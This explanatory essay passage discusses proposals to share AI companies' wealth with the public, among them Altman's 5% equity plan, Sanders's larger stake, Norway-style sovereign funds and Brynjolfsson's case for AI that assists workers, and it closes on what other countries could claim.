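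A government that doesn't own the source of the wealth has to ask for a share or take one. Altman has suggested that every leading American AI company give the government 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Hill and Menke calculate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that these stakes in six companies would be worth about $800 billion. They object that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and they rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investments now contribute more to the public budget than oil does.

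A permanent fund of this size would pay each American only about $94 a year if it spent 4% of its $800 billion annually. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half of the major AI companies, which would make a fund of about $7 trillion. At 4%, that fund would pay each American about $820 a year. Alaska's permanent fund has usually paid residents between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in the past decade.

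President Trump said "I might" when TIME asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to Intel, in which the government bought a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in 2025 without a board seat. Buying a stake with public money gives the public a share of later growth, but unlike Altman's plan, it doesn't transfer existing wealth from the owners.

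Cameron thinks a wealth fund doesn't suit AI companies because they are too different from oil. An oil field stays where it is, whereas an AI company can lose its customers to a rival within months. But a fund that owns AI shares is a kind of insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares fall but people keep their wages, and if AI replaces workers, the shares may rise. The insurance fails if competition keeps AI companies' profits low. A tax on all large profits would be safer than a stake in six companies chosen in 2026, because it would also apply to any landowner or power company that ended up with the profits instead.

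In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. A government with 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever it made a rule that hurt OpenAI's profits. It might still make the rule, but OpenAI could cite the government's loss as an argument against it.

Sanders's plan depends on the state's power, while Altman's needs the companies to agree unless Congress makes it compulsory. Carvalho argues that elites who no longer need workers will have no incentive to support a basic income. If he is right, elites will be least willing to share their returns voluntarily when people most need the money.

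### AI that assists workers

A fund or a cap gives people money after they have lost their bargaining power. Brynjolfsson would rather have them keep that power, and so avoid the Turing Trap, by favouring AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. Companies would give up some savings on wages, and workers would benefit from the start instead of waiting for a windfall.

He thinks technologists, managers and policy-makers all lean too far towards replacing workers. Researchers like copying a human skill because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business. A firm that replaces a worker also doesn't pay for the harm to her family and town, so its incentive to replace her is too strong.

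To show the limits of replacement, he imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

A government could encourage AI that assists workers by taxing pay less and machines more, or by funding research into tools for workers. But it would struggle to distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. The same model can help an analyst write twice as many reports or let her firm dismiss half its analysts, and the outcome depends largely on how many more reports customers want. Any firm can also undo the policy by replacing its staff when that becomes cheaper. The approach could preserve workers'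 bargaining power for some years, perhaps long enough to pass laws that share the returns. To continue it once human-level AI exists, a government would have to forbid firms from using that AI or pay them not to use it.

### What other countries could claim

The OpenAI Foundation can spend its money anywhere, since its mission covers all of humanity, and a Windfall Clause could name beneficiaries across the world. But people in other countries would depend on the goodwill of a few American directors. Governments mainly provide for their own residents. Alaska pays Alaskans, and the proposed federal funds would belong to the United States, although AI companies earn money from customers everywhere. Musk has offered "every kid in America" a share in SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, according to *Safety net cue* in the Indian newspaper Mint.

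O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that AI depends heavily on insecure, low-paid data work in poorer countries while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. They argue for governing AI as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone. That would give other countries a right to share in the returns, but no international body could make the United States or China honour it. Even the whole $800 billion from Altman's plan would give each of the world's 8 billion people a single payment of $100.

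Governments elsewhere can tax AI services sold to their residents or buy shares in the AI companies that are publicly listed. Norway has the money to buy many shares, but a poor country whose workers labelled the training data has little to invest, and its residents buy too little AI for a tax to raise much.
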